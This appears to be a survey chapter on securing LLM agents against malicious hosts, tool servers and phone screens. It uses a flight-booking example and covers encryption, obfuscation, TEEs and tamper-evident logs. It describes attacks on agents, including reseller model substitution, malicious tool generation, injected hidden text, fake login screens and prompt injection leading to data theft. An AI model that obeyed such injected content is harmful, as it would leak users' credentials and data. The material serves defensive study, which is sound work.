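Eleven of the 24 services (46%) matched a different model from the one they advertised. For example, two sold GPT-5 but gave answers resembling those of GLM-4, a much smaller model with downloadable weights. In a controlled trial, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all eleven mismatches. Four of the mismatches don't look like attempts to save money, because the services matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. These could reflect carelessness or an error in the test.

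The services also performed worse on some tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the three resellers. The style test identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so substitution of another model has not been shown to cause the drop. The resellers may have changed the model's settings or interfered with the requests in some other way.

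A quick test can miss the substitution of one model for another. The model one service offered as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with downloadable weights. The official versions of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.6% and 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics. A customer who tried only science questions might not have noticed a difference.

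Wilhelm and colleagues identified four reasons to trust a host: blind faith, its reputation, the threat of punishment, and technical enforcement of its promises. They warned that reputation and punishment work poorly when violations are hard to discover. A large model provider has a valuable reputation to lose, but individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs. Four of the services had closed by the time the researchers studying them wrote up their results.

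### Tool servers

A tool that users install on their own computers is a form of mobile code, and they can confine it in a sandbox. They cannot confine a remote tool server this way, because its operator controls the machine that runs it. Most of the evidence concerns tools and skills that users install, such as the malicious skills in public registries. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that a single malicious entry in a registry can spread to every agent that automatically installs from that registry.

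Producing such tools takes little labour. *MalTool* (2026) used a coding model to generate malicious tools, checked whether they worked, and repeated the process until they did. It classified the tools by whether they violated confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that American's host violated in the fare example.

Remote servers are harder to survey because researchers cannot download and inspect their code. A hostile server can answer a researcher's calls correctly and mislead only selected customers.

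A tool server resembles a malicious host in some ways, but it does not hold the agent's memory, so American's server cannot read or erase United's $310 fare or Chris's $400 limit.

American's answer can still influence what the agent does next. The answer might promise to match any competitor's price and ask for the lowest fare found so far. If the model includes United's $310 fare in its next call, American can quote $309, just as the 1990s host did after reading the agent's memory. The request may be part of a genuine price-matching offer, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions could reasonably let it through.

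This kind of influence is less reliable than control over the machine. The model might not share the fare, and the harness, which American does not control, can block and log the call. But American's server can also use a hostile instruction to reach Chris's email and other accounts that it cannot access directly.

### Web pages and phone screens

The author of a web page or document has even less control over the agent, as does the attacker in *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones. This attacker publishes content or an ordinary app but cannot see inside the agent or change the user's request.

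A phone's screen is a particularly unreliable source of information because several apps can draw on it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested five open-source agents that run on a computer and control an Android phone through screenshots and simulated taps. The researchers installed a malicious app on the phone and tried seven attacks, usually running each one 20 times per agent. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks.

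| What the malicious app did | Agents affected | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed text too faint for people to notice | 5 | 18–20, depending on the model |
| Displayed text in areas hidden by the screen's rounded corners | 5 | Count not reported |
| Covered a real app with a fake login screen | 5 | 20 |
| Altered a screenshot before the agent received it | 4 | 19–20 |
| Intercepted text on its way to the phone's keyboard software | 3 | 20 |
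| Read typed text through Android's accessibility features | 5 | 20 |
| Caused the agent to run a command on the connected computer | 4 | 20 |

These trials measured success in different ways. Trials with faint or hidden text counted as successful if the model could read the words, whether or not it would have obeyed them. The fake login screen is stronger evidence of harm, because every agent entered the user's credentials. In a separate demonstration, the researchers combined several attacks to run a harmless command on the computer controlling the phone.

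The study shows that the attacks are possible but does not show that they are common. They work only if the user has installed a malicious app, and some also need permissions that the user must grant. The study did not test commercial agents, iPhones, or agents built into a phone by its manufacturer, which may have better defences.

Some of the flaws are easy to fix. One agent, MobA, was not vulnerable to altered screenshots because it sent each image directly to the computer instead of first saving it where other apps could change it. Another, Open-AutoGLM, encoded text so that the computer would not treat it as a command.

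The basic problem is harder, because the agents assume that the screen shows the true state of the phone. Agents that read Android's accessibility information, a structured description of the screen, are still vulnerable. *Not an A11y* (2026) examines attacks in which an honest agent reads accessibility content that an attacker has influenced. Asking the user to approve sensitive actions may also fail if the model decides what is sensitive, since a deceptive screen can make a payment look routine. The harness should decide that instead, based on the action itself.

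Android also gives these agents no reliable way to tell which app drew a login window. When Chris's agent connects to American's tool server, the encrypted connection can at least confirm that the server belongs to American. An agent working from a screenshot can't confirm that the app it sees is American's, and may type Chris's password into a copy.

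## Hiding a computation from the machine that runs it

Farmer, Guttman and Swarup argued in 1996 that a host must be able to read an agent's instructions and data in order to run it. Most researchers thought that only tamper-resistant hardware could get around this. In *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (1998), Sander and Tschudin pointed out that the argument was mistaken, because a host can do arithmetic on suitably encrypted numbers without being able to read them. They used this to hide what an agent calculates, provided that the calculation is a polynomial.

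### Computing with encrypted functions

The agent's owner encrypts a function f and sends it to the host. The host applies the encrypted function to its own data x and returns an encrypted f(x), which only the owner can decrypt.

Paillier encryption is one scheme that allows this. Its public key contains a number g and a number n, which is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt m, the owner picks a random number r and calculates:

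E(m) = gᵐ · rⁿ mod n²

Here "mod n²" means the remainder after division by n². Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the exponents of g, so E(a) · E(b) is an encryption of a + b. Raising E(a) to the power k gives an encryption of ka. The host can therefore add two encrypted numbers, or multiply one by a number it knows.

Suppose Chris scores flights with the formula f(x) = 3x² + 5x + 2, where x is the flight time in hours and a lower score is better. He doesn't want the airlines to know how much he dislikes long flights, so his agent carries only E(3), E(5) and E(2). American's flight takes four hours. American's host calculates:

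E(3)¹⁶ = E(48)

E(5)⁴ = E(20)

E(48) · E(20) · E(2) = E(70)

The host returns E(70), and Chris decrypts it. American knows that the formula has three coefficients, but not what they are.

The encryption scheme has to support the operations the calculation uses. RSA, for example, lets a host multiply encrypted numbers but not add them. A set of slides titled *homomorphic encryption* calculates the perimeter of a rectangle by adding RSA ciphertexts, and the result decrypts to 42 instead of 20.

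### Trying other inputs

American can still cheat when the formula is encrypted. Its host can enter three hours instead of four. It can also skip the calculation and encrypt a score of its own choice, since anyone can encrypt with the public key.

The agent also can't act on the result. Only Chris can decrypt the score, so the agent can't compare it with United's and book the better flight. If the agent carried the decryption key, American could read the key too.

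Suppose the agent instead used a method that revealed each score to the host. American could then run the agent with several flight times and find that f(0) = 2, f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 24. For a formula ax² + bx + c, these three results are enough to find every coefficient. They mean that c = 2, a + b = 8 and 4a + 2b = 22, so a = 3 and b = 5.

Claessens and colleagues describe the same weakness in X-Cash, a 1998 payment system for agents. The agent carried signed code that calculated how much its owner would pay for any offer. A seller could run the code on several offers before submitting the most profitable one.

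In 2001, Algesheimer, Cachin, Camenisch and Karjoth concluded that keeping the function secret from a host that learns any of its output requires some trust in a third party or a tamper-resistant device. They proposed using an online service as the third party. The owner scrambles the function so that running it takes one key for each bit of the input. The agent carries two encrypted keys per bit, one for 0 and one for 1, which only the service can decrypt. The host asks for the keys that match its input, and the service never releases the other key of a pair, so the host can run the function on only one input.

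The service learns nothing about the function, so many users who don't know each other could share the service. They have to trust it not to collude with a host, because together the two could unlock every key and try every input. The protocol was practical only for small functions.

### Signing without giving away the key

An agent that books a flight may need to sign a contract. If it carries its owner's private key, the host running it can sign anything in the owner's name. Encrypting the signing function isn't enough, because the host could still use it to sign a contract the owner never wanted.

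Sander and Tschudin proposed "undetachable" signatures, which tie the signing function to the owner's conditions. Claessens and colleagues describe a later version that uses RSA. Chris writes his requirements, such as one seat to Boston for at most $400, and hashes them to get a number h. He signs this number with his private exponent d, which gives k = hᵈ mod n. The agent carries h and k, but not d. American hashes its offer to get a number x and calculates:

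m = hˣ mod n

s = kˣ mod n

Since kˣ = (hᵈ)ˣ = (hˣ)ᵈ, s is Chris's valid signature on m. American cannot produce a signature that leaves out Chris's requirements, and anyone who checks the contract can reject an offer of $450.

The method protects the key, but American has to know the requirements to complete the contract, so it can read Chris's $400 limit and charge $399.

Claessens and colleagues also suggest dividing a signing key among n agents on different hosts, so that signing requires any k of them to cooperate. This works as long as fewer than k of the hosts are malicious. The scheme suits purchases that several independent companies can help with, but each purchase then depends on more machines being available.

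### Fully homomorphic encryption

Paillier encryption cannot multiply two encrypted numbers together, which most programs need to do. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which allows any number of additions and multiplications. These are enough to build any computation.

Encryption in these schemes adds a small random error, called noise, to each number, and every multiplication makes the noise larger. If it grows too large, decryption gives the wrong answer. Gentry solved this by having the host run the decryption procedure on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This step, called bootstrapping, is slow, but it produces a new encryption of the same number with less noise, without revealing the number or the key to the host.

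Most recent work on running language models under encryption uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on long lists of encrypted numbers. Models also use exponentials, square roots and division, which CKKS doesn't provide, so researchers replace them with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* that a wider range requires a more complex polynomial. Language models occasionally produce very large internal values, which widen the range for every calculation. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) reduce these values by adding fixed tokens (words or parts of words) to the start of the prompt and by spreading each extreme value over many positions.

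The computing time required has fallen quickly. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest of the results below, from a program that automatically divides the work among several graphics processors (GPUs). The 2025 figure comes from Jayashankar and colleagues, whom Park and colleagues cite.

| Work | Model | Encrypted input | GPUs | Time to process the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
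| Jayashankar and colleagues (2025) | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 295 seconds |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |

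On eight H100s, the time to read a 128-token prompt fell by a factor of almost 12 between the 2025 result and the one You and colleagues published in November 2026. But 128 tokens is about a paragraph of text, and these times exclude generating the reply, which took Park and colleagues' system 33 seconds per token. At that speed, a 100-token tool call would take 55 minutes, and an agent may make dozens of calls in one task.

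In May 2026, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues surveyed the field in *SoK* and found that encrypted models ran roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary ones. The largest encrypted model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Only 20% of the implementations both ran an unmodified standard model and kept the whole prompt encrypted. They concluded that the method works but is still impractical for many applications where a person is waiting for the answer.

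Even a fast version would protect only part of an LLM agent's work. The model's reply comes back encrypted, so Chris's computer has to decrypt each tool call and carry it out. This would keep his emails from the model provider and any router in between, but it would not hide a booking from American, which has to read the booking to accept it.

Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol. A dishonest provider could run a smaller model on the encrypted prompt and charge for the larger one. Some resellers already appear to do this with unencrypted prompts.

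### The time-limited black box

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same work but is hard to understand. Unlike an encrypted function, an obfuscated agent can make decisions and act on them while it is on the host.

Fritz Hohl assumed that a determined person could eventually understand any obfuscated program, so in 1998 he proposed giving each agent an expiry date. He called this a time-limited black box. Suppose American needs at least an hour to analyse Chris's agent. If the agent's authority to buy a ticket lasts 30 minutes, it will expire before American works out how to misuse it.

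Two years later, *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 2000) listed the unsolved problems. Nobody knew whether any obfuscation technique was hard enough to break, how to calculate a safe expiry date, or how much the technique would slow an agent down. Function encryption was no closer to use, since it worked for only a narrow class of functions and nobody had built a working system.

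The expiry date is the weakest part of the proposal. It depends on the best tools and the fastest computers that any host might have, which the agent's author can't know. It also protects only secrets that lose their value quickly. An airline that extracts Chris's credit card number after two hours can still use it, even though the agent has expired. Claessens and colleagues therefore recommend obfuscation only for secrets that are valid for a short time.

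Another proposal, environmental key generation, encrypts part of an agent with a key derived from data the agent is meant to find. For example, the key might be derived from a particular flight number, so that a host without this flight could not decrypt the agent's instructions for booking it. But a malicious host controls the agent's input, and can supply one flight number after another until the instructions are decrypted.

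### Why perfect obfuscation is impossible

In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can make every program a "virtual black box". The obfuscated code of such a program would reveal nothing beyond what someone could learn by running the program on inputs of their choice.

The proof constructs a program that gives away a secret to anyone who has its code, however well scrambled. Choose three long random numbers, a, b and c. The program P takes an input x and follows these rules:

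- If x is the number a, return b.
- If x is a program that returns b when given a, return c.
- Otherwise, return 0.

Someone who can only run P will almost certainly see nothing but zeros. To get any other answer, they would have to guess a or b, which are too long to guess.

Someone who has an obfuscated copy of P can give the copy to itself as input. The copy still does what P does, so it returns b when given a. That satisfies the second rule, so the output is c. This works without understanding the code. Any obfuscator that preserves what P does will also preserve this weakness. The full proof is longer, partly because it also covers circuits, which have fixed-length inputs and so can't simply take their own description as input.

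The theorem rules out a method that can hide every program, but some programs may still be possible to hide. Few people would write a program like P for any practical purpose, but Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption and signature schemes that nobody can safely obfuscate. An agent's author therefore can't assume that a general-purpose obfuscator will protect a signing key.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

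Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal that their theorem does not rule out. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, an indistinguishability obfuscator makes their obfuscated versions impossible to tell apart in practice. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), this kind of obfuscation is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation, at least for efficient obfuscators.

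Suppose Chris's agent calculates a spending limit of $400 from his salary and savings, then accepts any fare up to that limit. Another program could contain only the number 400, with padding to make it the same size. Both programs accept the same fares, so nobody could tell their obfuscated versions apart. The second program never contained Chris's salary, so the obfuscated version of the first can't reveal it either.

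Indistinguishability obfuscation can hide how an agent reaches its decisions but not what it decides, so it doesn't protect the $400 limit. American can still find the limit by offering different fares and seeing which ones the agent accepts.

Researchers first proposed a general construction in 2013, but the obfuscated programs were enormous. In one early line of work, their size grew as about the eleventh power of the original program's size, and later as the fifth. Even at the fifth power, doubling a program's length made its obfuscated form 32 times as large. With more recent constructions, the size grows much more slowly.

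Confidence in the security of these schemes has also improved. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai) bases a construction on four well-founded assumptions instead of newly invented ones. It is still unclear whether any scheme can resist quantum computers. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) notes that current lattice-based candidates rely on new assumptions, many of which researchers have broken.

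None of this is close to hiding an LLM agent. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) describes the technique as far from practical, although the paper's own scheme removes a major source of inefficiency. In its 2026 roadmap, PSE, a cryptography research group, set a goal of obfuscating programs that take at least 64 bits of input, which is enough for eight characters of plain English text.

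### Secure coprocessors

A computer must read a program to run it, so the hardware approach is to keep the computer's owner out. Tygar and Yee observed that mainframes used to be physically secure, whereas the best protection on most workstations was an easily picked front-panel lock. They proposed adding a secure coprocessor, a small computer in a package built to resist physical attack.

An agent's owner could encrypt the agent so that only a particular coprocessor could decrypt it. American would own the device and supply its power but could not look inside. Wilhelm and colleagues argued that such hardware divides trust among several parties, each responsible for a specific task. For example, Chris could rely on the manufacturer to build the device properly without trusting American.

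In *Bennet's Research Summary*, Yee describes Sanctuary, a project that combined physical security with cryptography to run mobile agents remotely. Similar hardware was already on sale. IBM announced its 4758 coprocessor in the summer of 1997, according to *Secure Coprocessors Research* (Yee, 2004). But such devices mainly served banks, and Hohl wrote in 2000 that no commercial application was creating demand for them on agent platforms. Claessens and colleagues thought they were too expensive for many uses.

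A secure package also does not protect against flaws in the software inside it. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an IBM 4758 without opening it. They exploited a flaw in its banking software using commands that the software allowed.

### TEEs and confidential GPUs

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) made protected hardware much cheaper by building it into ordinary processors. Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, protected part of a program. Later designs from AMD, Intel and Arm protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software can run in it with few changes. The processor stops the operating system and the cloud operator's software from reading the protected memory, and the Intel and AMD designs encrypt data before sending it to the memory chips.

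Large language models need GPUs, which the early TEEs did not cover. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, was the company's first GPU with a confidential mode. It encrypts the data that travels between the GPU and a TEE on the main processor, and it can separately prove its identity and settings. In 2024, Phala Network, which sells confidential computing services, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests on this GPU. Fully homomorphic encryption gives stronger secrecy because the host never has the unencrypted data, but it takes thousands of times as much computation.

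### Attestation step by step

A TEE is useful to a remote user only if they can tell a real one from an imitation. Attestation provides the evidence. Suppose Chris wants to send his travel plans to an agent in a cloud provider's TEE:

1. The processor's maker gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key.
2. The processor hashes the agent's software as it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
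3. Chris's computer sends the TEE a new random number.
4. The software in the TEE creates its own pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the random number, the new public key, and the processor's security settings.
6. Chris's computer checks the signature and the maker's certificate. It confirms that the random number is the one it sent, that debugging is off, and that the measurement matches software he is willing to use.
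7. His computer encrypts the travel plans with the public key from the report.

The random number prevents the provider from reusing a report from before it changed the software. Including the public key in the report prevents the provider from forwarding a genuine report from a TEE and then reading Chris's data on an unprotected machine, because that machine would not have the private key.

Chris still needs to know which measurement to expect. He can't tell from a hash what the software does, so somebody has to publish the source code, show that it produces this hash, and review it. Most users will rely on someone else to do this.

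### AgenTEE

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents that run on a phone or similar device. The same group's Airlock system used Arm's protected virtual machines to contain an agent. AgenTEE uses them to protect the agent and the model from the device's own operating system. The user's phone is the potentially malicious host here, because its operating system might let the user copy a company's valuable model.

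The agent's software, the model and any third-party applications each run in a separate protected machine, which Arm calls a realm. Each realm starts with publicly available software and sends an attestation report to the company responsible for that realm. If the report is satisfactory, the company sends back its secrets, such as the model's parameters or the agent's prompts. The realms then attest to one another and communicate through memory that the phone's operating system cannot read.

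This arrangement removes about 300,000 lines of code from the trusted computing base, because the realms don't need to trust the hypervisor, the program that manages the device's virtual machines. They rely instead on the hardware and about 27,000 lines of firmware.

The researchers tested a chatbot and a trip-planning agent. AgenTEE added less than 5.15% to the total response time compared with running the agent and model as ordinary processes. With a model of about 1 billion parameters, the chatbot's median time rose from 277.8 to 289.6 seconds.

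Those times are long because of the hardware. No processor with Arm's design was on sale, so the researchers imitated it on an inexpensive development board and ran small models without a GPU. The percentages are promising but may not hold on real phones. The researchers excluded physical attacks and side channels, such as leaks through the processor's timing.

### Private AI clouds

Several companies already use protected hardware for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. One example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers running approved software can read it, and Apple lists that software in a public log where outside researchers can inspect it. The servers are designed to delete the request after answering and have no remote login that would let staff read it.

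In 2025, Meta described a similar system using AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google launched Private AI Compute on its own AI chips. These services make it much harder for a single employee to read users' requests or for the company to change the software without anyone noticing.

However, they don't remove the need to trust the company. Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and runs the data centres, so it could in principle deceive its users by certifying a false server. Meta relies on AMD and Nvidia to vouch for the hardware, but still has physical possession of it.

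An agent also needs to send information out of the protected area. Apple's servers could plan Chris's trip without Apple reading his emails, but booking the flight would still give American his name and travel dates.

### Physical attacks

The old secure coprocessors kept their memory inside a tamper-resistant package. An ordinary server's memory is on removable modules, so its owner can put a device between the memory and the processor. In 2025, several research groups used such devices to defeat TEEs from Intel and AMD.

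One attack, Battering RAM, redirected the processor's memory accesses with a device that cost about $50. Two others, WireTap and TEE.fail, recorded encrypted data on its way to memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Because the encryption always gave the same result for the same data at the same address, the researchers could recognize repeated values, which they used to recover secret keys.

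Some of the stolen keys were the ones that processors use for attestation, so the damage extends far beyond one machine. An attacker with such a key can sign a report stating that software is running in a genuine TEE when it is running on a computer with no protection. TEE.fail showed that an attacker could also use this to undermine confidential GPUs without breaking into the GPU itself.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attackers with this kind of physical access, and Nvidia also said that physical security is needed. Their position is reasonable when a customer rents servers from a large cloud provider. The provider can guard its buildings, and a dishonest technician would have to install the device without being caught. The TEE still protects customers from remote intruders and from administrators who have no physical access to the machine.

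It is much less reassuring for the problem mobile agent researchers were trying to solve, because American owns the computer that Chris's agent visits, can open it at any time, and has a financial reason to do so. A user can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from processors that a reputable cloud provider has registered as its own. But this is a return to one of the older answers to malicious hosts, sending agents only to hosts with a reputation to protect.

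### What attestation cannot show

A valid report identifies the software that a TEE loaded but doesn't show that the software behaves well. If Chris's agent has a flaw, the measurement of the flawed version will be correct. The measurement also doesn't change if an attacker exploits the flaw an hour later.

A realm's initial measurement may not identify the model it runs. In AgenTEE, the model's parameters arrive after the realm has started, so the measurement doesn't include them. A provider that wants to prove which model it runs can use software that accepts only parameters with a particular hash, and include this software in the measurement.

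Attestation also does not ensure that an agent receives accurate input. A TEE would keep American from reading United's $310 offer and undercutting it by a dollar, but American could still report a false baggage fee or switch the computer off. If the agent saves encrypted records to American's disk, American can't read them, but it can replace them with an older copy unless the agent can reliably tell which version is the latest.

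Prompt injection works just as well inside a TEE. If the agent reads the fake email that asks for a passport scan, it may send Chris's passport to a thief over an encrypted connection, even though its harness and model match the attestation report. The cloud operator, who might otherwise have noticed, can't see what the agent is doing. An agent hidden from its host therefore needs monitoring inside the TEE, or a supervisor in a second TEE, as in Airlock.

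## Detecting tampering after the agent has run

Encrypted functions, obfuscation and secure coprocessors are meant to stop a host from misusing an agent, but none of them was practical for ordinary agents in the 1990s. Researchers therefore also worked on ways for an agent's owner to find evidence of misuse afterwards. Jansen and Karygiannis observed in 1999 that methods for protecting agents relied more on detection than methods for protecting hosts did, which emphasized prevention.

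Chris's signature on the agent provides little of this evidence, because it doesn't cover anything the agent collects on the way.

### Three fares and a changing key

Suppose the agent visits United, American and Delta, which quote $420, $390 and $405. Delta's host could make Delta look cheapest by raising American's stored fare to $450. A system has forward integrity if the owner can detect any change a dishonest host makes to results the agent collected at earlier, honest hosts.

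Bennet Yee proposed partial result authentication codes for this. Chris gives the agent a secret key, k₁, and keeps a copy. At United, the agent uses k₁ to calculate a code for the fare. Nobody can produce this code without k₁. Before leaving, the agent derives a new key from k₁ with a one-way function f, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and erases k₁.

| Airline | Fare | Key the agent holds there | Entries the airline could forge with this key |
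|---|---|---|---|
| United | $420 | k₁ | United's, American's and Delta's |
| American | $390 | k₂ = f(k₁) | American's and Delta's |
| Delta | $405 | k₃ = f(k₂) | Delta's |

When the agent returns, Chris derives the same keys and recalculates the codes. Delta's host can read k₃ but cannot derive k₂ from it, so it cannot make a valid code for a $450 fare from American.

However, the agent erases its keys on the host's own computer, so the host can copy them first. If United keeps k₁, it can derive k₂ and k₃ at any time. Zhou, Onieva and Lopez explain in *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack* that United can use these keys if the agent visits again or a later host cooperates. United could then change American's fare to $450, lower its own to $400, and attach valid codes to both.

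The codes also convince nobody except Chris. He knows all the keys, so he could have written the entries himself.

*Security in the Sanctuary System* (Hohlfeld, Ojha and Yee, 2002) describes a logging library that uses changing keys in this way. Cryptographers designed such keys to change over time, so that a thief who stole today's key could not alter yesterday's records. Sanctuary changes them at each new host instead. It also offers a version with digital signatures.

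Claessens and colleagues mention a simpler method for some applications, where the owner plants dummy data that an honest host would leave unchanged. Chris could give his agent a fake $380 quote from an invented airline. If the quote is missing when the agent returns, some host has been deleting its competitors' fares.

### Chained signatures

*Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents* (Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü, 1998) describes a scheme in which each host signs its own entry. An entry contains the encrypted fare, a hash that links it to the earlier entries, and the identity of the next host. Only Chris can decrypt the fare. Delta cannot alter American's entry without American's private key. American cannot alter it later either, because Delta's entry depends on the original.

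United and Delta can still cooperate to remove American. United signs a new entry that names Delta as the next host, Delta adds its fare, and they discard United's original entry and everything after it. Every signature in the new chain is valid. If the agent chose its own route, Chris has no reason to expect a quote from American, so he buys Delta's $405 ticket. With a fixed route, Chris could tell that American's quote was missing, but the agent could no longer change its route based on what it learned along the way.

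Zhou and colleagues describe several attempts to fix this. A 2002 scheme by Cheng and Wei required each host to get the previous host to countersign its entry, but it failed when an agent's route looped back to an earlier host. Zhou and colleagues' own version links each entry to the two hosts before it and withstands any two dishonest hosts working together, but not three. It also needs the previous host to be online to countersign, and each host learns the identities of the two before it.

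Roth (2002) found flaws in protocols by Karjoth's group and two others, including some that used secure coprocessors. The attacks interleave separate runs of a protocol. For example, a dishonest host might send out an agent of its own to collect signed entries, then move them into Chris's agent. Preventing this requires each entry to identify the agent it belongs to. Hohlfeld and colleagues do this by naming each agent after the parts of it that never change. Roth also published repaired protocols designed to resist interleaving.

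### Recording the route

Hosts can also keep a signed record of where the agent has been, called a path history. Each host adds a signed entry with its own identity and the next host's, and the signature covers the previous entry. A new host can read the record and refuse an agent that has visited a host it distrusts. According to Jansen and Karygiannis, a path history cannot stop a host from misbehaving, but it may deter one, because the host cannot later deny having received the agent. Checking the signatures takes longer as the route grows.

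Two agents can instead track each other, each reporting its last, current and next host to its partner. This requires a secure connection between the agents and assumes that few hosts are dishonest and that those few are unlikely to cooperate. If one agent disappears while moving between hosts, its partner cannot determine which of the two hosts destroyed it.

### Re-running the agent

Signed entries show what each host reported, but not whether it ran the agent correctly. *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 1998) proposed that each host keep a log, or trace, of the agent's execution. The host signs a hash of the trace and a hash of the agent's final state, and sends both to the next host. The host keeps the trace, but the signed hashes commit it to one version of events. If the agent's owner becomes suspicious, they request the traces, check them against the hashes and run the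 agent again.

The trace needs to record only information from outside the agent, because Chris can recalculate everything else. Suppose United's total price is $420. American's trace shows a fare of $390 and a bag fee of $40, but the agent left with American listed as the cheapest airline. When Chris re-runs the agent with these inputs, it calculates a total of $430 and keeps United as the cheapest. American's signature on the wrong result is evidence that its host did not run the code correctly.

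Re-running the agent would not help if American had recorded a false bag fee of zero, because the false input leads to the result American wanted. Chris could still use the signed trace if American later charged him $40. *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) lists two other attacks that re-running cannot detect. A host can read the agent's secrets, or make the agent buy something and then send on an untouched copy.

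Hosts have to store traces in case an owner asks for them, and the owner checks only after the agent has returned. In *Certificates for Mobile Code Security*, Tan and Moreau (2002) have a trusted third party check the traces and certify the result. Hohl has each host repeat the previous host's run of the agent before continuing. This catches errors sooner but roughly doubles the computation, and two dishonest hosts in a row can cover for each other. The second host also sees all the inputs from the first, so American would have to give Delta everything it told the agent.

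### Replication and voting

*Cryptographic Support for Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing* (Minsky, van Renesse and colleagues, 1996) describes sending out several copies of an agent. With three copies, each stage of the task runs on three hosts. Every host in the next stage accepts the result that at least two of those three agree on, so one dishonest host per stage cannot change the accepted result.

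Voting is not enough, because two hosts that were never part of the task could pretend to be in the last stage and outvote the real one. Each copy therefore has to carry proof of where it came from, such as a piece of a secret. Dishonest hosts in different stages could pool their pieces, so the hosts have to divide the secret again at every vote. With three copies, the simplest way of doing this triples the message size at each stage, so messages are 59,049 times as large after ten stages. Minsky and colleagues developed two protocols that avoid this growth.

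Replication can save time when some hosts are slow, because a vote needs only a majority of the copies. Minsky and colleagues simulated agents on 14 workstations, with a 2% chance that any host was 350 times slower than normal. This slowed a single agent about sixfold, but a task with three copies by only 20%. With seven copies, the delay was negligible.

The method assumes that honest copies produce the same result and that several independent hosts can do the same work. But only American Airlines has its own fares, for example, and Hohl doubted that companies would give their data to others for this purpose. If one company runs all the copies, they share an administrator or run identical software, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into all.

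### What carries over to LLM agents

Changing keys and chained signatures are the easiest techniques to reuse. American's tool server cannot alter the fares in Chris's harness, so these techniques mainly protect the harness's log from someone who takes over the harness. If the harness changes its key after every entry, an agent that takes control at noon cannot rewrite the morning's entries. It could still cut off the end of the log, so the harness should regularly send the latest hash to another machine.

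Some software already chains its records. According to the company Diagrid, version 1.18 of Dapr, a framework for running applications, signs each batch of events in a workflow and includes a hash of the previous signature. This makes later changes detectable. But an operator that controls the signing software could sign a false history from the start.

Voting works less well. Honest copies of an LLM agent may choose different flights, so disagreement doesn't mean that a host cheated. Agreement is weak evidence too, because an email that misleads one copy of a model may mislead them all.

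Re-running an LLM agent is harder than re-running a mobile agent. The fares have usually changed, and the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model. Even an unchanged model normally chooses words partly at random, and its answers can still vary with this randomness switched off. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in groups, and the size of a group affects how numbers are rounded. The company's modified software made all 1,000 answers identical, but in a separate speed test it took 42 seconds instead of 26.

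An owner can avoid re-running the model by recording its replies as inputs, just as Vigna's traces record an airline's fares. *Interaction tracing for mobile agent security*, a University of Southampton thesis, applies this approach to the whole mobile agent, treating it as a black box and recording only its inputs and outputs. For Chris's agent, the log would contain every model reply and tool result. The harness is ordinary software, so an auditor could re-run it with these replies and check that it made the right tool calls. The auditor also needs to know that the replies are genuine, since a dishonest operator could have made them up.

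### How VET authenticates an agent

Grigor and colleagues address this problem with Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), published in December 2025. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools, and the method for checking each one's output. The document's hash is the agent's ID, so an operator cannot change any of these without changing the ID. The sample document for a trading agent specifies a version of GPT-4o, its web address, and hashes of the code that builds requests and interprets replies.

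Over a normal encrypted web connection, the operator cannot prove that a reply is genuine, because both ends share the same keys and the operator could have forged it. VET adds a notary, a third party that holds part of the operator's key material during the connection. The operator and the notary must cooperate to communicate with the model provider, but only the operator can read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the transcript. The operator can reveal the relevant parts to a verifier and hide others, such as its access key or a confidential prompt.

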